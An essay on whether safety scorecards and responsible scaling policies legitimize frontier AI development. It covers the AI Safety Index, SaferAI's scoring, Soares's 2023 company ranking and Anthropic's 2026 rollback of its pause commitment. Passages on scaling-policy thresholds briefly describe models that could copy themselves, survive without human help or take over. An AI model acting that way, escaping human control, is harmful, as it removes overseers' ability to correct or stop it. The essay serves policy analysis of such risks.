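# Whether grading and ranking AI companies' safety practices legitimizes frontier development

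## The scorecards and the objection to them

A safety scorecard grades or scores several AI companies on the same criteria. Academics and nonprofits have published them since 2023. The criteria include whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, whether outsiders can check the tests, and what the company has promised to do if a test goes badly. The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the edition released in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F. The top grade, a C+, went to Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models.

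News reports mentioned both the low grade and the first place, in varying order. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East opened by saying that Anthropic had "eclipsed its competitors". An Agence France-Presse story named Anthropic as top scorer in its first clause and said in the next that the industry was failing to combat "existential" threats. NDTV and eNCA ran that story under headlines that stressed the failure, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* and *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

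Some of the people behind the grades oppose frontier AI development altogether. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that when the Index came out, Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the institute, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Others who share his alarm doubt that anyone who believes this should be grading the companies.

Reformist and abolitionist critics of AI companies disagree about frontier development, which means building AI systems at or beyond the most capable level that exists. Reformists criticize the companies to make this development safer, while abolitionists think it should stop, at least until someone can show it to be safe. The two may agree on every fact about a company and still disagree on whether to publish a grade for it. Abolitionists fear that grading legitimizes frontier development, meaning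 that it makes the activity seem acceptable to the public, officials, workers or customers. Legitimation doesn't have to be intentional, so an abolitionist who publishes a scorecard is as open to the charge as anyone else.

### Who scores what

Four scorecards come up again and again in this dispute.

- The Future of Life Institute grades safety conduct as a whole, with 37 indicators in six domains that run from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers.
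- SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores what companies have put in writing about managing catastrophic risks. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, applied 65 criteria to the policies of twelve companies.
- AI Lab Watch, a website that one researcher runs, scores what companies do to avert catastrophes from advanced AI. Its founder, Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information.
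- A Stanford-led group scores openness: how much companies disclose about their training data, computing power, models and users. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, covered thirteen companies.

The scorecards cover different subjects, so they rank companies differently. IBM leads the Stanford group's index with 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, but the Future of Life Institute does not grade IBM.

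Much of the scoring concerns safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and lists twelve developers that have since published a framework. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic has a responsible scaling policy (RSP), which ties further scaling, meaning the training of ever more capable models, to protective measures. Many frameworks have contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment if stated safety conditions are not met. Abolitionists consider the pause commitment the part that matters, because it is the only part under which a company would ever stop.

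### Coming first and failing

A score can measure a company against other companies (a relative standard) or against a fixed level, such as acceptable risk (an absolute standard). All companies may fail an absolute standard.

SaferAI's study shows how one company can do well on the first sort and badly on the second. Anthropic ranked first of twelve, with a score of 34%. Stelling and colleagues write that a low-scoring framework, taken at face value, "likely describes inadequate risk management". They also calculate that a company that copied the best-scoring of the twelve companies' provisions on every criterion would get 54%. But they took their criteria from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they call the result an aspirational benchmark and acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% measures how much of that benchmark it has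 written down, not the odds of a disaster.

Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, said in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) that companies at first had no written plans, so it was a big step when many of them wrote some. He added that many of the plans were still far from what experts consider adequate.

The Future of Life Institute likewise gives its panel grading scales with absolute standards, so a company cannot earn an A just by being better than weak competitors. Yet it prints the companies in order of score, and its first key finding is about who stayed on top. Even if it didn't rank them, readers could sort the nine scores themselves. Calling a company the "least bad lab" means that it is judged the safest of those building frontier systems, but not necessarily safe enough by an absolute standard.

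### Four claims inside the objection

The objection that grading these companies legitimizes them is too broad to test as a whole. It contains at least four claims, and evidence could support one while refuting another.

1. Ranking implies that some way of building frontier systems is acceptable. A list with a top has a winner, and readers may take "came first" to mean "is safe". Two days after the July 2026 Index appeared, the journalist Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world", and cited independent experts for it. Those experts had given the company a D+ for its preparations against losing control of very capable systems. Krishan's article is hostile to Anthropic and the quotation marks in his title are ironic, so it shows how a ranking gets shortened in the retelling, and nothing about what his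 readers came to believe. To settle the matter one would compare people who see a ranking with people who see only the failing grades, and ask both groups whether companies should be building these systems.

2. Good relative marks give a company reputation, staff, customers or political standing. Some people plainly read the grades with purchases in mind: eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), in the trade press, says that the results raise questions about "vendor governance", which is a buyer's concern. An analysis from Fudan University argues that Anthropic has built a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. The means it describes are defense work, cybersecurity and policy advocacy, so it supports the view that a name for safety is worth money without showing that scorecards supply the name. One of the institute's own reviewers raised the worry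 about "safety-washing", in which companies sell their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal where the largest risks are concerned. Good evidence for this claim would be hires, contracts or invitations to advise governments that followed a grade and would not have come without it.

3. Criteria drawn from company practice leave out the question whether to build at all. Anyone can check this one by reading the criteria. Among the institute's 37 indicators, one records whether a company has endorsed a statement of October 2025 that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. That indicator is one of ten in its domain, and the domain is one of six that count equally. A reviewer who gave all ten the same weight would let it decide about a sixtieth of the overall grade.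 SaferAI's criteria are a harder case for the objection, because they come from other industries and not from AI companies, and its benchmark asks for a commitment to pause when safeguards fall short. But airlines and nuclear plants already have society's permission to operate. Rules for running them well presuppose an answer to the question that abolitionists want to ask about AI.

4. Arguing over details takes attention from stopping. There is certainly a great deal of detail. SaferAI's researchers scored 780 pairs of company and criterion, and wrote more than 100,000 words to explain the scores and suggest improvements. Details also invite disputes about method. Mistral, the French company that finished last in July 2026, told Axios that the Index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and modify. Whatever its merits, that complaint is about how to grade, and a reply to it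 would be about grading too. On the other side, the institute's panel used the same report to demand that companies honor their promises to pause, so the details and the demand can share a page. This is the hardest of the four claims to test, because one would have to know what the graders, reporters and officials would have done with their time otherwise.

### Three replies

Defenders of scorecards first answer that failing grades are evidence against leaving safety to the companies. WKNO's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a report on the July 2026 Index from public radio's *Here & Now*, has that reading in its title. The panel likewise concluded that the credibility of frontier safety can no longer rest on self-governance and needs outside verification. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Tegmark blamed the previous edition's poor grades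 on a lack of regulation. An abolitionist can accept all of this and remain dissatisfied, because the failure of self-regulation is a reason for regulation, and a regulated industry would still build frontier systems. The argument from a failing grade to a halt also requires the premise that no achievable set of rules would bring the companies up to an acceptable level, which a grade alone does not establish.

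Another reply is that comparison gives companies a reason to improve. In an earlier exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge scored companies against 42 recommended policies, hoping to encourage a "race to the top". Stelling and colleagues add that once one company makes a commitment, its rivals can no longer call that commitment impractical. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions", citing the fact that more than half of them now answer it. But he has a stake in the survey's success, and answering a questionnaire takes little effort.

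The Stanford group's index has a less encouraging record. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly added companies account for some of the fall, but Meta dropped 29 points and OpenAI 14. Wan and colleagues also found that five of the most important companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all ranked in the middle. They infer that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If the same is true of safety grades, comparison would lead the weakest companies to improve but not the leaders, which weakens the case for grading. First place would also be worth less to the winner than the objection assumes.

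This reply and the claim about reputation depend on the same mechanism. Stelling and colleagues expect public scores to work because companies care about recruits and about their relations with regulators. If a bad score drives recruits away, a good one presumably attracts some, so a defender who relies on the penalty also has to account for the reward.

The last reply to the objection is that critics who ignore details lose credibility. Companies differ and their staff know it, and an official who hears that they are all alike can quickly find out that only some of them publish a safety framework. Credibility is a particular problem for graders with known commitments. Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that its panel includes several researchers who share that concern. One way to address such suspicion may be SaferAI's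 practice of publishing the quotations and reasoning behind every score, which lets readers who distrust the grader check the grade. The scorecards contain no data on whether officials and the public listen more to critics who work this way than to critics who simply say "stop".

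## Nate Soares ranks the companies and fails them all, 2023

In October 2023 Nate Soares, who wanted an indefinite halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI, ranked the safety policies of six companies that build frontier systems. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that warns of human extinction from AI. Ahead of its AI Safety Summit, the UK government had asked companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas, to make their practices more transparent and help good ones spread. Most of the answers appeared on 27 October, and Soares posted his review four days later.

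The review, MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), includes a second ranking by Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely. It leaves out a seventh company, Inflection, which joined the list late. Soares went through the government's requests, then listed what else he thought governments should do, and finally compared the companies.

### The nine requests

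The government's first heading was "responsible capability scaling". Soares rejected the premise, writing that "there is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now." He thought any technical work that brings smarter-than-human AI closer carries an unacceptable risk. He still thought it was good for companies to write down when they would pause, as a first step toward not advancing at all.

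Soares would have preferred developers to promise not to scale unless they really needed to, and to list the signs that they needed to. Instead they scaled by default, and the most conscientious of them gave vague conditions for stopping. Soares called this a recipe for disaster. Although he rejected the premise, he gave the better companies a little credit, because he thought this disaster would be more dignified than one in which companies scale without admitting that there might be a problem.

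He judged the other eight requests one at a time, and mostly approved of them.

| What the government asked for | Soares's verdict |
|---|---|
| Model evaluations and red teaming (having people attack a model to find its faults) | Harmless, and useful in the right circumstances |
| Reporting and information sharing | Clearly good |
| Security, including for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | Good, but the government should add that the world can't survive open release of weights indefinitely |
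| A way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | Does no harm |
| Labels for AI-generated material | Good infrastructure, especially if someone can track down violations |
| Research on the risks of AI | Covers important things but sounds "off-key" |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Nice to have, but little defense against existential risk |
| Controls and audits of training data | Fine, but minor |

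Soares's reasons show that he could approve of a request without approving of frontier development. He valued evaluations mainly because they might show sooner that a shutdown is necessary, or slow the race a little, whereas a reformist would value them for making the next model safer to release.

Soares objected to the wording of the research heading. The phrase "identify and address the emerging risks" suggested to him a company that watches its models, fixes whatever looks risky and carries on. He thought it likely that the whole current way of building AI does not scale safely to superintelligence. He would have preferred a phrase such as "prioritizing technical AI alignment research", meaning research on making AI systems behave as intended, because it leaves room for the discovery that an entire line of development has to be abandoned. One of the main complaints against grading is that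 the criteria leave out whether companies should build frontier AI at all. Soares, an abolitionist, shows that a reviewer can point out this omission while answering the questionnaire.

### Independent actuaries

Soares considered the exercise useful but much less important than five other things he thought governments should do: limit computing power and capabilities, centralize and monitor chips, halt the development of better chips indefinitely, set up independent risk assessments, and have a plan for what to do at the brink.

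Soares proposed that a panel of independent actuaries estimate the danger from each major company, separately from the value of what it offers. The estimates would help determine whether a company should be allowed to continue. In theory, they could also set an insurance premium, which the company would pay immediately to the people of the world because it puts them at risk. In a footnote, he adds that a fully correct scheme would also hold money for future people, because those now alive might otherwise trade away the future for a small gain. Soares wanted the panel because every company will say that it is careful enough, and governments need a way to avoid relying on its claim.

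Such a panel could apply the absolute standard that abolitionists want. But actuaries normally work from records of past losses, and there are none for human extinction. Soares also left alignment research off his list of priorities because he doubted that companies and regulators could evaluate progress in it. A panel that couldn't evaluate that progress either would have trouble judging how much danger remained. The premium is also a problem for abolitionists, because a company that has paid it can claim to have bought the right to impose the risk. A panel that could refuse every company would avoid that problem.

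The plan for the brink covers a situation that no company's grade can capture, in which the tests come out badly and the leading companies say they can't proceed safely, but small research groups are not far behind them. Even a perfect pause commitment at each leading company would then only gain time.

### Three rankings

Soares wrote that, on a skim, none of the companies' policies met a threshold of "basic sanity / minimal adequacy" and that all of them implied huge and unnecessary risks to civilization. He then ranked them, preferring Anthropic's policy to OpenAI's mainly because Anthropic seemed to take ASL-4 more seriously. ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, is a tier in Anthropic's responsible scaling policy for systems more dangerous than those the company had at the time.

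Gray presented Soares's ranking and his own alongside a third, by the academic reviewers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whom he calls CFI.

| Company | Soares | Gray | CFI reviewers, with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1–2 (level) | 1 (82%) |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1–2 (level) | 2–4 (74%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 2–4 (75%) |
| Microsoft | 4 | 4 | 2–4 (75%) |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 5 (58%) |
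| Meta | 6 | 6 | 6 (48%) |

The rankings differ more in the gaps between companies than in their order. Soares saw a wide gap between OpenAI and DeepMind, and Gray saw another between DeepMind and Microsoft. The CFI reviewers placed Anthropic well ahead and the next three companies almost level.

As Gray noted, the CFI reviewers assessed only whether the policies satisfied the government's requests, not whether the policies were good. The team of 15 gave each policy 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the government's 42 recommended practices, and at least two people scored or checked every item. On their scale 82% is a B, and only Meta's 48% is an F. Soares wrote in a footnote that he would give all the companies an F, although "some get a much higher F grade than others". Within days, Anthropic got a B from the CFI reviewers and an F from Soares for the same answers. Both graded against an absolute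 standard, which for the CFI reviewers was the government's list of good practices and for Soares was a tolerable level of risk to civilization.

Yet reviewers with such different standards agreed on the top and bottom of the ranking. This is some evidence that Soares's wish for a halt did not distort his comparison, although he had seen the CFI results when he published. It also means that readers cannot tell from the order alone whether a reviewer thinks the companies should be building these systems.

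The middle of Soares's list is less reliable. In an earlier draft he ranked Microsoft above DeepMind because he thought DeepMind steered the discussion toward short-term bias. Gray pointed out that DeepMind mentions helping a user to assemble a bioweapon, while Microsoft never brings up biological risks, nuclear risks or catastrophes, and Soares switched the two. But in the published review he still writes that Microsoft comes close to a low bar, "making lip service to many of the right high-level ideals and priorities", and that DeepMind misses it. DeepMind therefore ranks third despite doing worse against that bar than Microsoft in fourth, presumably because the switch came late.

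Gray doubted that written policies could support much of a ranking. He wrote that there isn't much to evaluate unless a company disputes the request or gives a plainly foolish answer. He asked whether it matters that one company pays at most $15,000 to people who report bugs and another pays $20,000. He also saw two subjects mixed together, security against thieves and safe deployment, and thought different companies were credible on each. He found the security of Amazon as a whole more impressive than that of Anthropic or OpenAI, but those two seemed to him to have thought hardest about deployment. He concluded that a meaningful evaluation would have to look at track records, which made him very interested in the actuaries.

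The CFI results support his view. Every company met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", so the reviewers suspected that its wording was too broad. Anthropic did particularly well on scaling because it alone had published a scaling policy, while DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost most of their points there. So a good part of Anthropic's lead came from being the first to publish a commitment. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing. The company removed that clause in February 2026, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

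### What survives quotation

Soares guarded against his ranking being read as an endorsement. He says in his opening summary that none of the policies are close to adequate, rejects responsible scaling long before he ranks any company, and repeatedly calls for an indefinite pause. Even his praise would be hard to use in an advertisement, since he credits Anthropic and OpenAI only with doing better than the rest at paying lip service.

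Soares put the F in a poor place. It appears only in the sixth footnote, while the ranking is a single line in the main text with Anthropic's name first, so anyone could quote the ranking without the grade. The remark that some policies are "importantly better than others" could also be quoted without the judgment just before it, that all of them are inadequate. Soares could easily have written a line such as "all F, in this order", which would have made the grade much harder to leave out.

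A small shift of this kind occurred in an automated summary of the same review, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Soares had written of "whether labs should be allowed to continue at all", but the summary said that actuaries could help determine "which labs can continue operating". This replaces a question that every company could fail with one about which companies to select. Because the summary was automated, it shows only how easily the change happens.

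The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Responsible Scaling Policies*, began his summary of Soares's thoughts on the government's requests with "mostly good things, better than nothing". That is fair to most of the nine verdicts, but it leaves out that Soares wanted frontier development stopped. There is little sign that anyone used the ranking to praise Anthropic. However, it appeared on MIRI's site and on forums where many readers already knew Soares's views, so it was a weak test of how the public would interpret such a ranking.

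Replies to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* on LessWrong compared the companies. One commenter thought Anthropic's position was considerably better than OpenAI's because it included a concrete policy with tests and commitments. Another answered that the policy was less concrete than it sounded, since Anthropic could work through its own checklist and never have to stop. This commenter found the "who is doing better than whom" frame sometimes useful but mostly distracting at that point, and wanted more talented people to work on government measures that went beyond anything the companies would agree to.

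The thread is a small test of the claim that details crowd out the question of stopping. The specialists in it argued at length about what exactly Anthropic had promised, but they soon reached the larger question of who should bear the burden of proof. The commenter defending Anthropic's policy agreed that it was safer, and probably appropriate, to put the burden on those who want to scale, with some worry that evidence of safety might itself require scaling.

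Mowshowitz valued comparison for another reason. He wrote in *On the UK Summit* that publishing the policies let outsiders "know who is being how responsible" and push for better policies or government action. *New voluntary commitments*, a later forum post on the promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, complained that people paid almost no attention to what the documents said or whether companies followed them, and that discussion came down to which companies had a safety plan. If so, most of the audience missed the careful distinctions that Soares and Gray drew, and companies got credit just for having a document.

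### "Grading on a curve"

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they return to differences between companies when they answer the question *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?* They say no, because cutting corners is often profitable. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, and crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, yet both are still very large companies. The two examples are selected, but they give reason to doubt that a bad safety record, let alone a bad safety grade, will push a company out of the market.

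The authors are harsher about Anthropic than Soares was in 2023. They write that the more cautious companies "are still reckless", that Anthropic changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it can't meet them, and that it benefits greatly from observers "grading on a curve". They argue that in other industries nobody would praise the restraint of a company whose chief executive admits that it endangers billions of lives. They credit that executive, Dario Amodei, with being clear that there are dangers, but find it disingenuous of him to compare AI to cars and airplanes while putting the chance of a civilization-level catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

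Soares and Yudkowsky still compare companies, since "more cautious" and "less reckless" are both comparisons, but the scale has changed. Calling a company less reckless also calls it reckless, so a reader can't quote the ranking without the failing grade, which was possible with the line from 2023.

Soares now more often treats the companies as a group. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment about the book, he described Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that never set out merely to make chatbots. On the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), he argued for an international ban on research toward superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* reported that by October 2026 he was calling on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and to favor specialized uses such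 as cancer research, a demand that applies to every company regardless of its rank.

Yudkowsky was blunter after Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. In a remark quoted by commenters under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in it. The commenters disputed how good the evidence was that he had never believed in it. His colleague Soares had ranked the policy first in 2023 but still failed it, and someone who remembered only the ranking might have expected more of the policy than Soares did.

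## The dispute over responsible scaling policies, 2023 to 2026

Six weeks after Anthropic released its responsible scaling policy, Soares ranked it first but gave it a failing grade. People who shared many of his fears were already arguing over it. Several of its defenders said they would prefer a worldwide pause, and one of its harshest critics compared it clause by clause with an international standard. They disagreed about whether judging such a policy on its details means accepting that scaling may continue.

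### How a responsible scaling policy works

Anthropic (2023) built the policy on AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level pairs a set of dangerous capabilities with the protections required for models that have them. A chess program belongs on level 1. Anthropic put its own 2023 models on level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little to what a search engine offers. A model reaches level 3 if it substantially raises the risk that someone will deliberately cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model also reaches level 3 if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that show early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

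Some protections have to be in place before training continues. For level 3 these are mostly security measures, strong enough that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal the model's weights and that states could do so only at significant expense. Other protections have to be in place before anyone uses the model. The main requirement at level 3 is that world-class experts who attack the model fail to get seriously dangerous help from it.

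Anthropic promised to run tests every three months and each time a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It wanted the tests to give a warning while a model still needed six times more effective compute to reach the danger level. A model just below the warning level at one test would have grown fourfold by the next, and would still be a factor of 1.5 short of the danger level.

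If a test indicated danger and the next level's protections were missing, Anthropic had to stop training and find out whether the result was a false alarm. If the danger was real, training could resume only once the company had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the UK government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy.

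The pause was designed to be temporary, however. Anthropic wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe. It also had not yet defined level 4, but promised to do so before training a level 3 model. Readers could therefore judge the rules for the next generation of models, but not for the later systems that abolitionists fear most.

### The case for a first step

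The idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) came from ARC Evals, now called METR, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. When Christiano defended RSPs in October 2023, he shared the abolitionists' view that developers were unprepared for very powerful AI and that, in an ideal world, pausing immediately would be safest. He thought a lasting global pause that also covered chip production would reduce risk more than any RSP, but he didn't expect governments to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. He also feared that a pause in the West alone would drive development to laxer countries, and that chips would pile up during the pause and allow faster catch-up afterward. He thought the risk at the time was low enough for a company to continue development if it had a good plan for detecting and responding to any increase.

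Christiano estimated that a very good RSP could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He did not consider it a substitute for regulation, since some companies would never adopt one, oversight would be weak, and the public should demand more safety than companies volunteer. He expected RSPs to make regulation easier by giving officials existing practices to build on and giving critics a text to attack. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

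Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy and previously worked at MIRI, made a bolder case in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who asks for a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into RSPs. He thought calls for a pause gave officials nothing definite to enact, while an RSP was concrete and companies would accept it more readily because it cost them future rather than present profits. He also argued that once most of an industry followed a standard, governments would know how to deal with the rest.

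In Hubinger's account, capability tests would be enough while models were weak. Before scaling a model that might be able to take over, a company would have to show that it understood the model's internal workings, which nobody could yet do. Either researchers would solve that problem or scaling would stop. He hoped governments would have made the requirement law by then.

He also sympathized with people who want a stop with no condition for resuming, but thought it unrealistic for the time being. He argued that the best route even to a full stop was an RSP with thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet. If he was right, people who want a full stop could argue over an RSP's details without conceding anything, because sufficiently demanding requirements amount to a ban, though only if someone can hold the company to them.

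One commenter replied that Hubinger was defending a much better policy than the one Anthropic had published, which amounted to "trust us" on level 4. The commenter also objected to calling a moratorium unrealistic, arguing that its chances depend partly on what respected groups say about it, so Anthropic and ARC Evals made it slightly less likely each time they dismissed the idea.

### Two ways to reject the framework

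Siméon Campos, whose organization SaferAI later scored such policies, had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power. He objected that RSPs skip the first step of ordinary risk management, deciding how much risk is acceptable. The US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs that would suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years, whereas Anthropic wrote only that a level 3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and that nobody could later tell a bad estimate from bad luck.

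Campos also objected that RSPs had no systematic procedure for finding unforeseen risks, although nuclear accidents have usually come as a surprise. His other complaint concerned ARC Evals' suggestion that companies could include a clause letting them continue if less careful rivals were pulling ahead. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and said it voided the commitment, because every company believes it is one of the good ones. Anthropic's narrower version applied to an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and required consultation with governments.

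Campos concluded that RSPs gave too optimistic a picture and would probably do harm unless the companies changed them. He had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that a level 3 system would cause human extinction, and got answers of up to 5%. A poll of acquaintances is poor evidence for such a number, and he proposed that an independent panel make the estimate. A defender answered that nobody thought the existing policies sufficient, and that the real disagreement was over whether weak rules now make strong rules easier to get later.

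Campos's method matters here because he examined the details closely without conceding anything. He used ISO 31000 for comparison, an international standard that lists deciding not to start or continue an activity as one way to treat its risk. A reviewer using that standard can work through every clause and still conclude that the company should stop.

Remmelt Ellen, who wanted scaling to end, objected that RSPs assume companies can manage the risks of scaling. In his view, models become exponentially harder to keep safe as they grow more complex and more connected to the outside world, so the only workable course is to stop scaling them. He argued that an RSP lets a company continue for as long as its own staff and trustees judge the risk of a directly caused catastrophe to be low enough, while creating a perception of safety and drawing effort away from policies against harms that are already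 growing. If governments wrote such rules into law, he argued, the industry would have captured its regulator. He also rejected Christiano's worry that chips would pile up during a pause, because he thought the companies' scaling attracts the investment in more chips.

If Ellen is right about complexity, no RSP could be good enough and there is little point in comparing them. But he did not demonstrate his claim that the difficulty grows exponentially. He also complained, as Campos did, that Anthropic had ignored established and more comprehensive ways of managing risk, which would matter little if no method could work.

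### "We're Not Ready"

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had helped develop RSPs. He wrote *We're Not Ready* (2023) to say publicly whether he favored a pause, and opened it by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90% if advanced AI arrived soon and on the current path. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation and possibly lasting decades, on more capable general systems, the chips for training them and the algorithms that improve them.

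Because most people did not share his views on AI risk, Holden Karnofsky worried that any pause would be only partial. Research might move to other countries, or a ban on large training runs might let chips and algorithms keep improving, so that progress would be faster than before once it resumed. He thought a US law against training runs beyond the current scale would probably be good, but a spottily enforced executive order that the next president might cancel would be bad. He saw RSPs as a compromise that could also attract people who considered the danger remote, small or manageable. People could agree on a few conditions that would justify a pause without ruling out others, then add to the list later.

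Campos replied that this was a compromise only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky. Karnofsky agreed, and said that compromising with people who want less caution was the most likely way to make progress. Another reader found Karnofsky's views very close to his own but wondered how much the conflict of interest influenced Karnofsky's preference for RSPs over a pause now. A third pointed to surveys showing public support for a strongly enforced pause, and argued that moral stigma could shut down AI research without any regulation. That reader had the most to fear from RSPs, because it is hard to stigmatize something labeled "responsible".

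### The word "responsible"

The name "responsible scaling policy" contains an endorsement, and even hostile critics have to repeat it to identify the policy they are criticizing. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* compared it to "responsible fishing" and "responsible diving", which imply that people can do these things responsibly and will continue to do them. The commenter suggested removing "scaling" from the name to show that scaling might not happen.

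Campos proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", which would not presuppose the result of a safety test that nobody had run yet. If a company could not rule out a 1% risk of extinction, he added, "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate. Christiano conceded that the name might be wrong, and that it was reasonable to complain that a private company imposing a 1% risk of extinction is not acting responsibly. But he also thought the name was useful, because a company that claims to act responsibly has to defend that claim when challenged.

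This is a small, concrete form of legitimation. It had reached government by the 2023 summit, for which companies described their plans under the UK's heading "responsible capability scaling". Nobody seems to have tested whether the phrase made officials or the public think better of scaling. OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose other names, though "preparedness" and "safety" are also flattering, as is the "safety" in Campos's own proposal. Anthropic kept its policy's title in 2026 when it gave up the commitment it had once called the policy's most notable aspect.

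### The pause commitment weakens

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

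Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep risks low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what remains of the duty to delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
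|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
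| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

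In a footnote on measuring risk in its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic refused to count the dangers of other companies' models as part of the background risk, because their posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The company thus held itself to an absolute standard. By 2026, its remaining duties to delay depended on where its competitors stood, and in one case on how safe they were.

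In the post that announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons.

- The tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial had not shown that it was high.
- Governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- The company might be unable to meet the higher levels on its own. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

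Anthropic said it could have defined levels 4 and 5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. According to Firstpost, it also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition".

In exchange, the company now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which a company can do without a policy.

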